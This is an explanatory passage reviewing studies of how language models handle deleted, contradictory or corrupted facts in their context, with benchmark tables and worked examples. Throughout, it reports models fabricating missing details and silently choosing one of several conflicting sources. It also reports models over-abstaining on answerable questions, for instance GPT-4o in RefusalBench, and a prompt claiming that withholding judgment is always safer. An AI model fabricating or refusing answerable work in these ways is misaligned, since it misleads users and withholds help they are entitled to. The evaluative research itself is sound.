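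Other failures were plainly fabrications. Each question in QASPER is about a particular computer science paper, and half of the sampled failures on its answerable questions involved words like "they" or "this study", whose referents are unknown without the paper. One question was whether "they" had evaluated their learned representations separately. Without the paper, GPT-3.5 answered "Yes", which happened to be right, although it had answered "No" when given the passage.

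Wen and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small metamorphic test. They took yes/no questions that GPT-3.5 had answered without a passage, such as "Is Apelin usually decreased in diabetes?", and replaced a key word with its opposite. The model still answered "yes" every time, even though "yes" couldn't be right for both versions of a question.

The wording of the instructions caused some of the failures. Flan-T5 never abstained on either yes/no dataset when the passage was missing, but the prompt had told it to answer such questions only with "Yes" or "No". Without that instruction, it abstained much more often.

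### Related text that doesn't contain the answer

Irrelevant text makes abstention easy, but a real retrieval system returns the most relevant passages it can find. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the passage that answered a legal question, along with others on the same topic, and supplied ten different passages. Models correctly recognized that the evidence was insufficient 95% of the time when the replacements were random, but only 74% to 77% of the time when any of three standard search methods chose them.

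A deletion can also leave a vaguer version of the fact behind. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) edited the text accompanying 130 questions about drugs and diseases in two ways. One edit deleted every sentence that named the disease. The other replaced the disease's name with the name of a broader family, so that "familial hyperlipidemia" might become "hyperlipidemia". Neither version identifies the specific disease, but models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the text named the broader family.

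These were small open models answering multiple-choice questions that included the option "Not enough information to tell". In a related experiment with unedited text, about half of the extra answers that the family name prompted were wrong. The list of options evidently contributed to the problem, because when Rayeed and colleagues asked similar questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a text that named only the family.

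Changing Marta Kolb's birthplace from "Linz" to "Upper Austria" is a different test from deleting it, and probably a harder one. Searching for leftover copies of the word "Linz" would not distinguish the two tests.

The user's question can supply misleading material too. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) describes a passage about the Normans that doesn't say how many settlements they controlled. A model says so if asked for the number, but if the question states that there were 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asks for the total population, it answers 4,800. In tests on maths problems, four models flagged an unsupported premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when it could be used to calculate an answer.

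The answer 4,800 isn't necessarily a failure, because the user asked for a calculation from stated assumptions. Madiraju acknowledges this, since the models were never instructed to reject premises in the question. The result is more worrying when a person or another program has inserted the price by mistake. A model that can detect that the passage gives no price may still calculate with a made-up one if the question contains it.

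### Maths problems without their numbers

A missing number in a maths problem is harder to fill from memory than a missing fact about the world. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, includes problems with such information removed. The researchers took maths and science problems that gave some information before the final question, and made a second copy of each with only the question. For example, the original might be "A baker sells 12 loaves a day at $3 each. How much does she earn in a week?" The second copy would then be "How much does she earn in a week?"

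Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill came from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Across the benchmark, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining by 24% on average. They often made up the missing information, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

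Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on solvable problems. However, it didn't abstain more often on the edited school maths problems, and it abstained less often on another set of unanswerable problems. The researchers suspect the training is responsible, because it rewards definite answers to solvable problems. Training only on such problems never rewards a model for saying that information is missing.

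Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. The judge that identified abstentions was also only 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. But a later paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), found a similar pattern in six pairs of small and medium-sized open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Relative to how well they answered solvable questions, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary ones.

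*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that reasoning models routinely identify the missing premise, then assume a default value and answer with confidence. Their behaviour changes when they are reminded to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't, which suggests that they can often recognize the gap but don't act on it. A tester can check for this by running each deletion with and without the reminder. If the fabrications disappear with the reminder, the model could recognize that the fact was missing.

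Instructions may also partly explain why models in one study rarely declined to answer because an image was missing. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), researchers removed the images from science questions and collected 31,248 responses from 28 models. The models noted the missing visual evidence and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of responses. But the prompt asked for an answer, and the text still contained clues. Accuracy fell by only 14.5 percentage points on average, so the other 90.8% of responses can't all have been fabrications.

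### Removing the right option from an exam

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exams. They removed the correct option from 250 of them and left the other 250 intact. Five models then chose one of the remaining wrong options at these rates:

| | Ordinary instructions | Instructions urging caution |
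|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Forcing models to choose an option would have produced a rate of 100% for every model, but this study let them leave the choice blank. The instructions asked for the best answer, or none if no option was appropriate. The format still encourages an answer, because an ordinary exam question always has a correct option and "the best answer" can mean the best of a poor selection. For example, if a question asks for the next step in treatment and doesn't list the ideal drug, the second-best drug may be a defensible choice.

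This edit also leaves all the facts about the patient in place. A model could reach the right diagnosis, fail to find it among the options and pick the closest one. That could be dangerous in a hospital, but it doesn't involve inventing a symptom or a test result. The rates of 55% to 81% therefore measure how readily models accept a faulty list of options and are a poor estimate of how often models fabricate when a document is missing a fact.

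The study's open-ended questions avoid the problem with lists. On 181 health questions that physicians had marked as low-risk but lacking context, GPT-5.4 answered without asking for more information 73% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 96% of the time. On questions that lacked context but might be urgent, the five models were not cautious enough in only 5% to 36% of cases. These aren't fabrication rates either, because general advice about a hand tremor can be sound even if a doctor would want to know more.

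#### Late-2026 models on Arctic science

Handler and colleagues removed options from one set of questions and left a different set intact, so they couldn't compare a model's answers to both versions of the same question. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* with eight recent models, including ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote 194 questions from published Arctic research, each with an explicit option to abstain, and made a second version of each question by replacing the right answer with another wrong one. The models answered each version three times.

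Replacing the right answer increased abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. The increase was largest for ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points), and it was statistically significant only for those two. The models differed much more in how often they abstained when the right answer was there:

- ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra almost never abstained (0.2% and 0.0%).
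- The two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time.
- The three Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time.
- ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time.

When the right answer was missing, ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions, but it would have abstained on most of them even if the answer had been present.

The models had to answer without seeing the research, so the small average increase is weaker evidence against them than it seems. A model that has never learned an obscure finding about sea ice can't tell that the right answer is missing. Wilcox and colleagues count abstention as a mistake whenever the right answer is available, but abstaining is the honest response for a model that doesn't know the answer. Lack of knowledge is a less plausible explanation in the medical study, where the models did well on the intact questions.

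### Asking about things that don't exist

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured fabrication with RIKER. This method fills a database with invented people, organizations and other details, then uses templates to turn the records into documents. Because the database is complete, the tester can be sure that a person or thing appears in none of the documents. Some questions are about such non-existent entities, and others are about details that a particular document leaves out.

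Roig ran 35 open-weight models on collections of about 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. The models that could handle longer inputs also received collections of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

| | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 1.19% | 3.19% | 10.25% |
| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The median fabrication rate at 32K was just over 25%. All these figures are for the temperature and hardware at which each model fabricated least, so ordinary users would probably see somewhat higher rates.

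The last column makes the effect of length look stronger than it was, because none of the five best models at 32K was tested at 200K. Comparing each model with itself is fairer. Between 32K and 128K, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. Among the models tested at all three lengths, GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to 14% to 70%, while Qwen3 Next 80B rose from 7% to 8% to 10%. Long inputs make many models fabricate more, but how much more varies by model.

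Models that were good at finding facts did not always avoid inventing them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about single documents but fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable questions.

Unlike a deletion test, RIKER doesn't compare two versions of the same document, so Roig can't check that the model would have answered the same question correctly with the fact in place. RIKER's questions may also be easier in one respect, because if a name appears nowhere in the documents, searching for it is enough to show that the answer isn't there. Deleting Kolb's birthplace leaves a text that still discusses her, her studies and perhaps several cities, any of which could lead a model to give an answer.

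Questions about a detail missing from an existing document are closer to deletion, but Roig reports a single combined rate for these and the questions about non-existent entities. RIKER does avoid two of the main difficulties with deletion, because the documents contain no overlooked second copy of the fact and the model has no real-world knowledge of it to draw on.

### Noticing that something is gone

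A model can avoid fabricating a deleted fact without knowing that anyone deleted it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could detect the deletion itself. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were number sequences, poems and changes to computer code. If the original sequence is 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy has 117, 125, 129, the answer is 121.

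The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, had an average F1 score of 71%. A short conventional program could get every item right. The three models tested on both tasks found inserted lines much more easily than missing ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input, has nothing to focus on where a line used to be. In support, they report that marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 67% to 83%.

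These models were new in early 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Even at the time, the low scores didn't show that the models would fabricate. In a deletion test, the model sees only the edited text about Kolb, without the original, and can respond correctly by checking whether that text gives her birthplace. A person reading the text for the first time can do that without suspecting an edit.

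A model could also notice that two paragraphs no longer fit together and still invent a city. Fu and colleagues say that their benchmark covers missing lines but not missing evidence. Their experiment with markers still suggests that testers should close up the text after a deletion, because a blank line or a row of dots might prompt the model to abstain and make it look more careful than it is.

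### Telling models not to make things up

The simplest remedy is an instruction to abstain when the information is missing. It often works, but it can also make a model abstain when the information is there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured both effects by inserting invented facts into long stretches of Balzac's novels. Their stricter prompt told the model to reply that the story didn't mention the information if that was the case, and ended with "Don't make it up." Averaged over many text lengths and positions, the results were:

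| | No fabrication: ordinary prompt | No fabrication: strict prompt | Stated facts found: ordinary prompt | Stated facts found: strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% | 89.8% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7% | 91.2% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 87.0% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 78.8% |

The trade-off was large only for ChatGPT-5-mini. At its maximum input length, the strict prompt cut the share of stated facts the model found from 89% to 72%. DeepSeek V3.2 fabricated less and still found almost as many stated facts, and the prompt made little difference to the other two models. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that ChatGPT-5-mini improved partly because it abstained too often.

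The medical study found a similar pattern. Its cautious instructions told models to abstain unless they were highly confident, and that withholding judgment was always safer than guessing. Across the five models, the average rate of choosing a wrong option fell from about 70% to 48%. Four of them lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on intact questions. Grok 3, which had by far the largest reduction in wrong choices, lost considerably more.

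Abstention is the wrong response to some missing items. If Kolb's name is missing from a complete guest list, she wasn't invited, but if the list is partial, she may have been. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests three models on this distinction. An instruction to abstain made them less likely to answer "no" when the information was incomplete, but more likely to answer "unknown" when it was complete. A tester who deletes an entry from a list should therefore check whether the text describes the list as complete, because the correct answer after the deletion may be "no".

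Instructions to abstain also work less well when the remaining text points toward an answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites experiments by Setiawan in which telling small models to abstain worked well for missing evidence but not for misleading evidence. The paper's own result is consistent with this. Rayeed and colleagues told their models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the text named only a broad category of disease, but the models still guessed.

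Further training can avoid the trade-off, at least on familiar kinds of questions. *SAGE-QA* reports that fine-tuning two Llama models on SQuAD 2.0 made both better at answering the answerable questions and at abstaining on the others. The larger model correctly abstained on 327 more unanswerable questions than the smaller one, while the two correctly answered almost the same number of answerable questions (4,684 and 4,681).

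## Contradicting a required fact

In a contradiction test, the text gives two conflicting versions of a fact, such as Linz and Steyr for Marta Kolb's birthplace. In a false-premise test, the question conflicts with the text, for example by asking why Kolb left Vienna when, according to the text, she never lived there. Both tests give the model relevant material, so it usually fails by giving an answer that hides the conflict, and less often by inventing something outright.

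### Silent choices

If the model answers "Linz" and doesn't mention Steyr, it has fabricated the certainty, though not the city, because a flat answer implies that the text settles the question, which it doesn't. This is true even if Kolb was born in Linz. A model that picked one of the two cities at random would be right half the time, and a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell that it was a guess.

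In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still check for this bias by swapping the two sentences about Kolb. Their order shouldn't matter unless one is worded as a correction. If the answer changes from "Linz" to "Steyr", the model was probably choosing by position.

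Many scoring methods miss silent choices because they count a claim as supported if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check each claim in a response against each document separately. Their main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. If this applies to four of the six claims in a response, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A second score takes the balance into account. If D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it, the claim scores

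D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

and the response's score is the average over its claims. A claim with nine documents for it and one against scores 0.1. Lower is better on both measures, and a model can lower its scores by hedging. "Most people should get vaccinated, but some have medical reasons not to" draws support from documents on both sides.

The researchers gave three models 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, with passages that disagreed. On average, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers had conflicting evidence, as did 53% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 54% of Qwen3 32B's. Prompts that encouraged balance made little difference. The strongest prompt lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's figure to 50% and raised Qwen3's to 56%.

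ConflictScore doesn't replace a test for ordinary fabrication. If a model invents a claim that no document mentions, no evidence conflicts with it, so the claim doesn't count against the model on the main score.

### When a model may choose

Some conflicts have a right answer. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each and had experts classify how the results were related.

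| Relation between sources | Questions | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | The *Titanic* sailed on "10th April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer directly |
| Complementary | 115 | Public transport beats driving in some cities but not others | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
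| Outdated information | 62 | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognize same-sex marriage | Prefer the most recent source |
| Misinformation | 5 | Two release dates for a season of *Prison Break* | Use the reliable source |

A model may choose one answer in the last two cases, where it can justify the choice by a source's date or authority. A date is a good reason only if the fact can change. A 2026 article is a better source than a 2022 one for the number of countries that recognize same-sex marriage, but not necessarily for Kolb's birthplace, since the later article might have corrected an error or introduced one. If a birth register says Linz and a fan site says Steyr, the model has a good reason to prefer Linz. Even then, it should name the source it relied on so that the reader can check the choice.

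Other conflicts disappear on closer reading. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", the result snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that each date referred to a different event in the company's history. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) points out that most research has models decide which statement to discard. It instead tests whether models can explain how both could be true. These explanations can also contain fabrications. If a model explains that Kolb was born in Steyr and registered in Linz, and no source mentions a registration, it has invented the registration to make the sources agree.

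Cattan and colleagues found that models usually gave accurate answers but often handled the conflict wrongly, for example by taking a side in a debate. Telling the models to identify the type of conflict first helped substantially. Their dataset has only five cases of misinformation, too few to test that category, so *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses the questions but adds a version with planted errors.

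### RefusalBench

FaithEval's inconsistent contexts all call for the answer "conflict", so they can't show whether a model knows when it may choose. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, designed some of their conflicts to be resolvable and others not. They started from questions that the context answers and introduced six kinds of defect:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for the bat's weight, and the text mentions a baseball bat and an animal |
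| Contradiction | The text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who the chief executive is, and the text doesn't name one |
| False premise | The question asks about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the text gives two salaries out of fifty |
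| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives only their dimensions |

They wrote 176 recipes for such edits, about ten for each defect at each of three intensities. At low intensity, the model should answer despite the defect. At medium and high intensity, it should abstain and give the right reason. The low-intensity items therefore work like control edits and measure over-abstention.

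The revenue conflict appears in the paper only as a definition, but the recipes in Muhamed and colleagues' catalogue show how to build it at each intensity:

- **Low.** The audited accounts give $10 million and an anonymous blog gives $12 million. This follows a recipe that sets an official source against a fringe one. The model should answer "$10 million".
- **Medium.** The annual report gives $10 million, and a filing with the regulator gives $12 million for the same year. The corresponding recipe uses two credible sources with conflicting dates. The model should abstain because the context is contradictory.
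- **High.** The recipe requires amounts that differ by at least a factor of ten, so the tester would have to change $12 million to something like $100 million. The model should abstain for the same reason.

The conflict is easier to notice at high intensity, but the context doesn't settle the question any better at medium intensity. The most helpful response to the medium version would probably give both amounts and their sources. RefusalBench instead told models to reply with only a code for the defect. A response that gave both amounts without the code would presumably count as a failure to abstain.

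#### How the models wrote and checked the items

1. **Base questions.** The researchers chose 100 short questions, each with one Wikipedia passage, from those that all the frontier models under test had answered correctly. They chose another 100, with ten passages each, on which leading models had received perfect scores.
2. **Generation.** Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro each applied the recipes to the base questions.
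3. **Checking.** All four models checked every item, including their own. They judged whether it followed the recipe, reached the intended intensity and called for the expected response. An item stayed only if all four approved it.
4. **Human audit.** An expert reviewed 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of those with one document and 88.3% of those with several. For contradictions, the pass rates were 96.7% and 93.3%.

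This produced 1,600 items with one document and 1,506 with several. Because the models had answered the original questions correctly, a failure on an edited version is probably due to the edit. But the questions were about real facts, so memory could also lead a model to choose one side of a contradiction.

Requiring unanimous approval was a weaker filter than it sounds. In a comparison on single-document items, GPT-4o and Nova Pro approved at least 99% of each model's items, so almost all rejections came from Claude and DeepSeek. Having several checkers still helped, because Claude rejected about a quarter of Nova Pro's items.

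Some of the recipes are also questionable. One medium-intensity example states that Alice hired Bob and that, according to a later entry, Bob hired Alice. The question is whom Alice hired, and the expected response is that the context is contradictory. But both statements could be true at different times, so "Bob" is a good answer. A low-intensity example asks what a Mars rover found with its new lidar sensor, but the text states only that its drill found traces of water. The expected answer is "traces of water", although abstaining would be more accurate. These examples come from the instructions to the generators and may not be among the final items, but they suggest that some of the over-abstention RefusalBench measured was justified.

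#### Detecting a defect and naming it

In June and July 2025, Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and variants, all of which have since been superseded. The table shows four of the nine frontier models. For each set, the first two columns cover items where the model should abstain, and the third covers items where it should answer.

| | One document: abstained | Right reason | Over-abstained | Several documents: abstained | Right reason | Over-abstained |
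|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.1% | 73.0% | 32.2% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.9% | 62.3% | 36.7% | 70.3% | 47.4% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 51.8% | 62.8% | 94.0% | 39.9% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 78.5% | 52.0% | 17.8% | 52.1% | 26.2% | 32.9% |

Claude scored highest at abstaining with the right reason when given one document (73.0%), and DeepSeek scored highest when given several (47.4%). Claude's lead with one document deserves some caution because Claude also helped write and check the items and graded the responses. Letting Claude reason longer before answering improved its score by less than one percentage point.

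GPT-4o would have come first if the researchers had counted only abstentions. With one document, it failed to abstain in 4.3% of the cases that called for it, but it also abstained on 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. With several documents, it abstained on nearly everything.

A model can detect a defect without correctly identifying it. When GPT-4o rightly abstained in the single-document set, it gave the right reason 54% of the time, compared with 82% for Claude. Detection matters more for catching fabrication, because a model that abstains for the wrong reason hasn't made anything up.

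The two skills came apart differently for contradictions and false premises. These are averages over the nine frontier models:

| | Named the defect | Abstained for another reason | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, one document | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| Contradiction, several documents | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| False premise, one document | 53% | 42% | 4% |
| False premise, several documents | 53% | 35% | 12% |

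Models noticed most contradictions when given one document. When given several, they answered 44% of the time, perhaps because a model can find an answer in one passage without comparing it with the others. The decline was steepest for Claude 4 Sonnet, which named 90% of the contradictions in the first set and 25% in the second. Some of these answers may be defensible, since it would often be reasonable to side with the majority if most of the relevant passages still gave the original fact.

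Models rarely answered questions with false premises, but they often misidentified what was wrong with them. With one document, they treated 40% of false premises as missing information. A response that the text doesn't explain why the Mars division failed is true and contains nothing invented, but it leaves the user believing that the company had a Mars division.

### False premises in real questions

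The models tested in RefusalBench could find the false premise by comparing the question with the text. People also ask such questions without supplying a text, and then the model has to rely on what it learned in training. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. A tester could therefore ask the same question twice, wording the claim first as a possibility and then as an established fact, and check whether the model's verdict on the claim changes.

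Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that low confidence doesn't work well as a signal that a model should abstain, for instance because a question has a false premise. The study covered five small open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and measured confidence using the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its own answer. Wagner sorted questions from the SelfAware dataset into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those with no definite answer. For Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. Low confidence was a sign that an answer was wrong, but it didn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model shouldn't have answered.

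Wagner also used CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, some with false premises. The table gives the probability that each signal correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of questions, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges are over the five models.

| Signal | Correct or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or unanswerable question (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
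|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| The words of the question alone | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Confidence was hardly better than guessing at detecting false premises. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound worked somewhat better for four of the five (0.64 to 0.67), but was worse than guessing for the fifth.

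Wagner read the internal state by training a simple classifier, or probe, on the numbers inside the model just before it starts to answer. The near-perfect scores on SelfAware are misleading, as Wagner acknowledges, because unanswerable questions in that dataset use different words from answerable ones. The CREPE result is more reliable and suggests that the models have some information about false premises that they don't use when answering. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B between the model's internal signal of whether a question has an answer and its tendency to abstain.

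#### Telling a model to challenge the premise

Wagner then gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. With ordinary instructions, it never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case, this instruction led it to fabricate an objection that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

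A tester who used only questions with false premises would have considered the instruction a great success. The test therefore also needs questions with sound premises, just as a deletion test needs control edits. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly reports that weak premise checking makes models worse at answering questions in general.

Wagner got better results by using the probe to decide which questions should come with the instruction. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the precision of the challenges (the share that were justified) rose from 74/(74 + 57), or 56%, to 42/(42 + 14), or 75%. Only about a quarter of CREPE's questions have false premises, and at that proportion precision would rise from about 30% to 50%. Both gains are smaller than Wagner's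 description of precision roughly tripling.

The probe also requires the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. A model can also be right to challenge a premise but give a wrong correction. When Llama challenged every premise it doubted, an automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false premises. The check missed some valid paraphrases, so the true figure may be higher.

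## Corrupting a required fact

In a corruption test, the tester replaces a required fact with a false version and leaves no trace of the original in the context. The model therefore can't find the error by comparing two statements, as it could with a contradiction. It can detect the error only if the false version is implausible or conflicts with what it learned in training.

### Four responses to an altered dose

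Suppose a hospital letter lists "methotrexate 10 mg once a week" for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Weekly doses are standard for this disease, and taking the drug daily by mistake can be fatal. The tester changes "week" to "day" and asks the model for the patient's dose.

| Response | Example | Faithful to the letter? | Factual? | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the altered text | "10 mg once a day" | Yes | No | No |
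| Restore the true value openly | "The letter has 10 mg once a day, but patients normally take this drug weekly, so it probably means once a week" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore it silently | "10 mg once a week" | No | Yes | No |
| Invent a third value | "10 mg every two weeks" | No | No | Yes |

Only the third value is a fabrication, because the letter or medical knowledge supports the other answers. If the model corrects the dose without saying so, this reader gets the right dose, but the error in the letter stays hidden, and the next reader may act on that error.

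The right response depends on the task. A model told to copy the medication list exactly, errors included, should write "once a day", but the same answer is a serious failure if the model was told to check the letter for dangerous doses. The question "What is the patient's dose?" doesn't specify which standard applies, and a tester who chooses one after seeing the answers can count the same answer as correct copying or as a missed error. FaithEval made its standard explicit by telling models to follow its false science passages, so a true answer from memory counted as wrong.

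Because the tester made the edit, they know both the original and the altered value and can sort the responses without an answer key. Whether the original value was true matters only if the responses are judged on factuality.

A model can restore the original fact only if it knows it, so a test of whether the model relies on memory or context needs real facts, not invented ones like Marta Kolb's birthplace.

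### How far the instructions decide

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 100 questions, each with one false sentence as the document. For example, one sentence named David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. One set of instructions told the models to use only the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge.

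| | Followed the document: "only the document" | Followed the document: "your own knowledge" | Matched neither answer: "your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% | 18 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 34 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% | 49 of 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% | 19 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% | 11 of 100 |

The percentages leave out responses that matched neither the false answer nor the remembered one. The last column comes from comparing the percentages with the separate results for obscure and well-known subjects. For Claude, those results add up to 5 responses that followed the document. That is 7.6% of 66, so 66 responses matched one of the two answers and the other 34 matched neither. Some of the 34 may be abstentions or short surnames that the scoring program missed, but any third values would also be in this group,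 so a tester looking for fabrication should read these responses first.

The instructions had the largest effect in the study, but the subject's familiarity also mattered. When told to use its own knowledge, Llama followed the false sentence for 56% of the obscure subjects and 27% of the well-known ones.

Models can also go along with a false claim inside a task even though they correct it when it appears alone. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task such as drafting a document. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the claims when they appeared alone, but went along with 259 of those (90%) inside a task. The rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight.

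Under a factuality standard these are failures, and a user who has made an honest mistake would usually want to know. But the tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so the models had some reason not to mention the mistake. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of the task per claim, and some models typically complied only after several, so the rates for a single request may be lower.

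### Fact-checking with altered evidence

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) compared corrupting evidence with deleting it. The study used 190 claims in each of four languages (English, German, Greek and Romanian), most of them false. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checking article, from which a language model had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways, affecting 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

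Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, read the evidence and chose between "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence". These are Llama's accuracy figures, with a dash where Shah gives the result only in a chart:

| Edit | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| Replace sentences with random ones (40%) | – | 66.8% |
| Delete sentences at random (40%) | – | 49.5% |
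| Delete the sentences most similar to the claim (40%) | 55.8% | – |
| Change details in the sentences most similar to the claim (40%) | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| The same (70%) | 16.8% | 24.2% |

Qwen started lower in English, at 58.4%, but the edits ranked similarly for both models. Changing the most relevant sentences lowered scores the most, followed by deleting them. Llama already scored poorly in Greek (24.7%) and Romanian (17.9%) with unedited evidence, and translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%.

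The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because only "Refuted" counted as a correct verdict. Suppose the claim is that a minister has resigned, and the edit changes "remains in office" to "has left office". "Supported" is then the faithful verdict, but it scores as an error. So does "Not Enough Evidence" after a deletion, though it may be the right response. The results show that altered evidence easily misleads these models, but not how often the models fabricated anything.

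Shah reports scoring only the claims labelled "Refuted", 181 in English and 109 in German. But the percentages correspond to whole numbers of claims only if the total is 190, so they probably show how often the model answered "Refuted" across all the claims.

Two judges, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, scored the models' explanations out of 25. They checked how well each explanation used the evidence supplied, whether its logic was sound, and whether it showed political, sociocultural or linguistic bias. They did not check the claims against outside knowledge, and their scores do not distinguish between the four responses to a corrupted fact.

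With the heaviest misleading edits, the score DeepSeek gave Llama in English fell only from 19 to 15.5, although accuracy fell from 80% to 17%. Shah suspects that the judges underestimate the damage. Another explanation is that Llama often reasoned acceptably from false evidence, and the judges had no reason to penalize that reasoning. Three of the five criteria also concern bias, which these edits were unlikely to affect.

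### Correcting a text that should stay as it is

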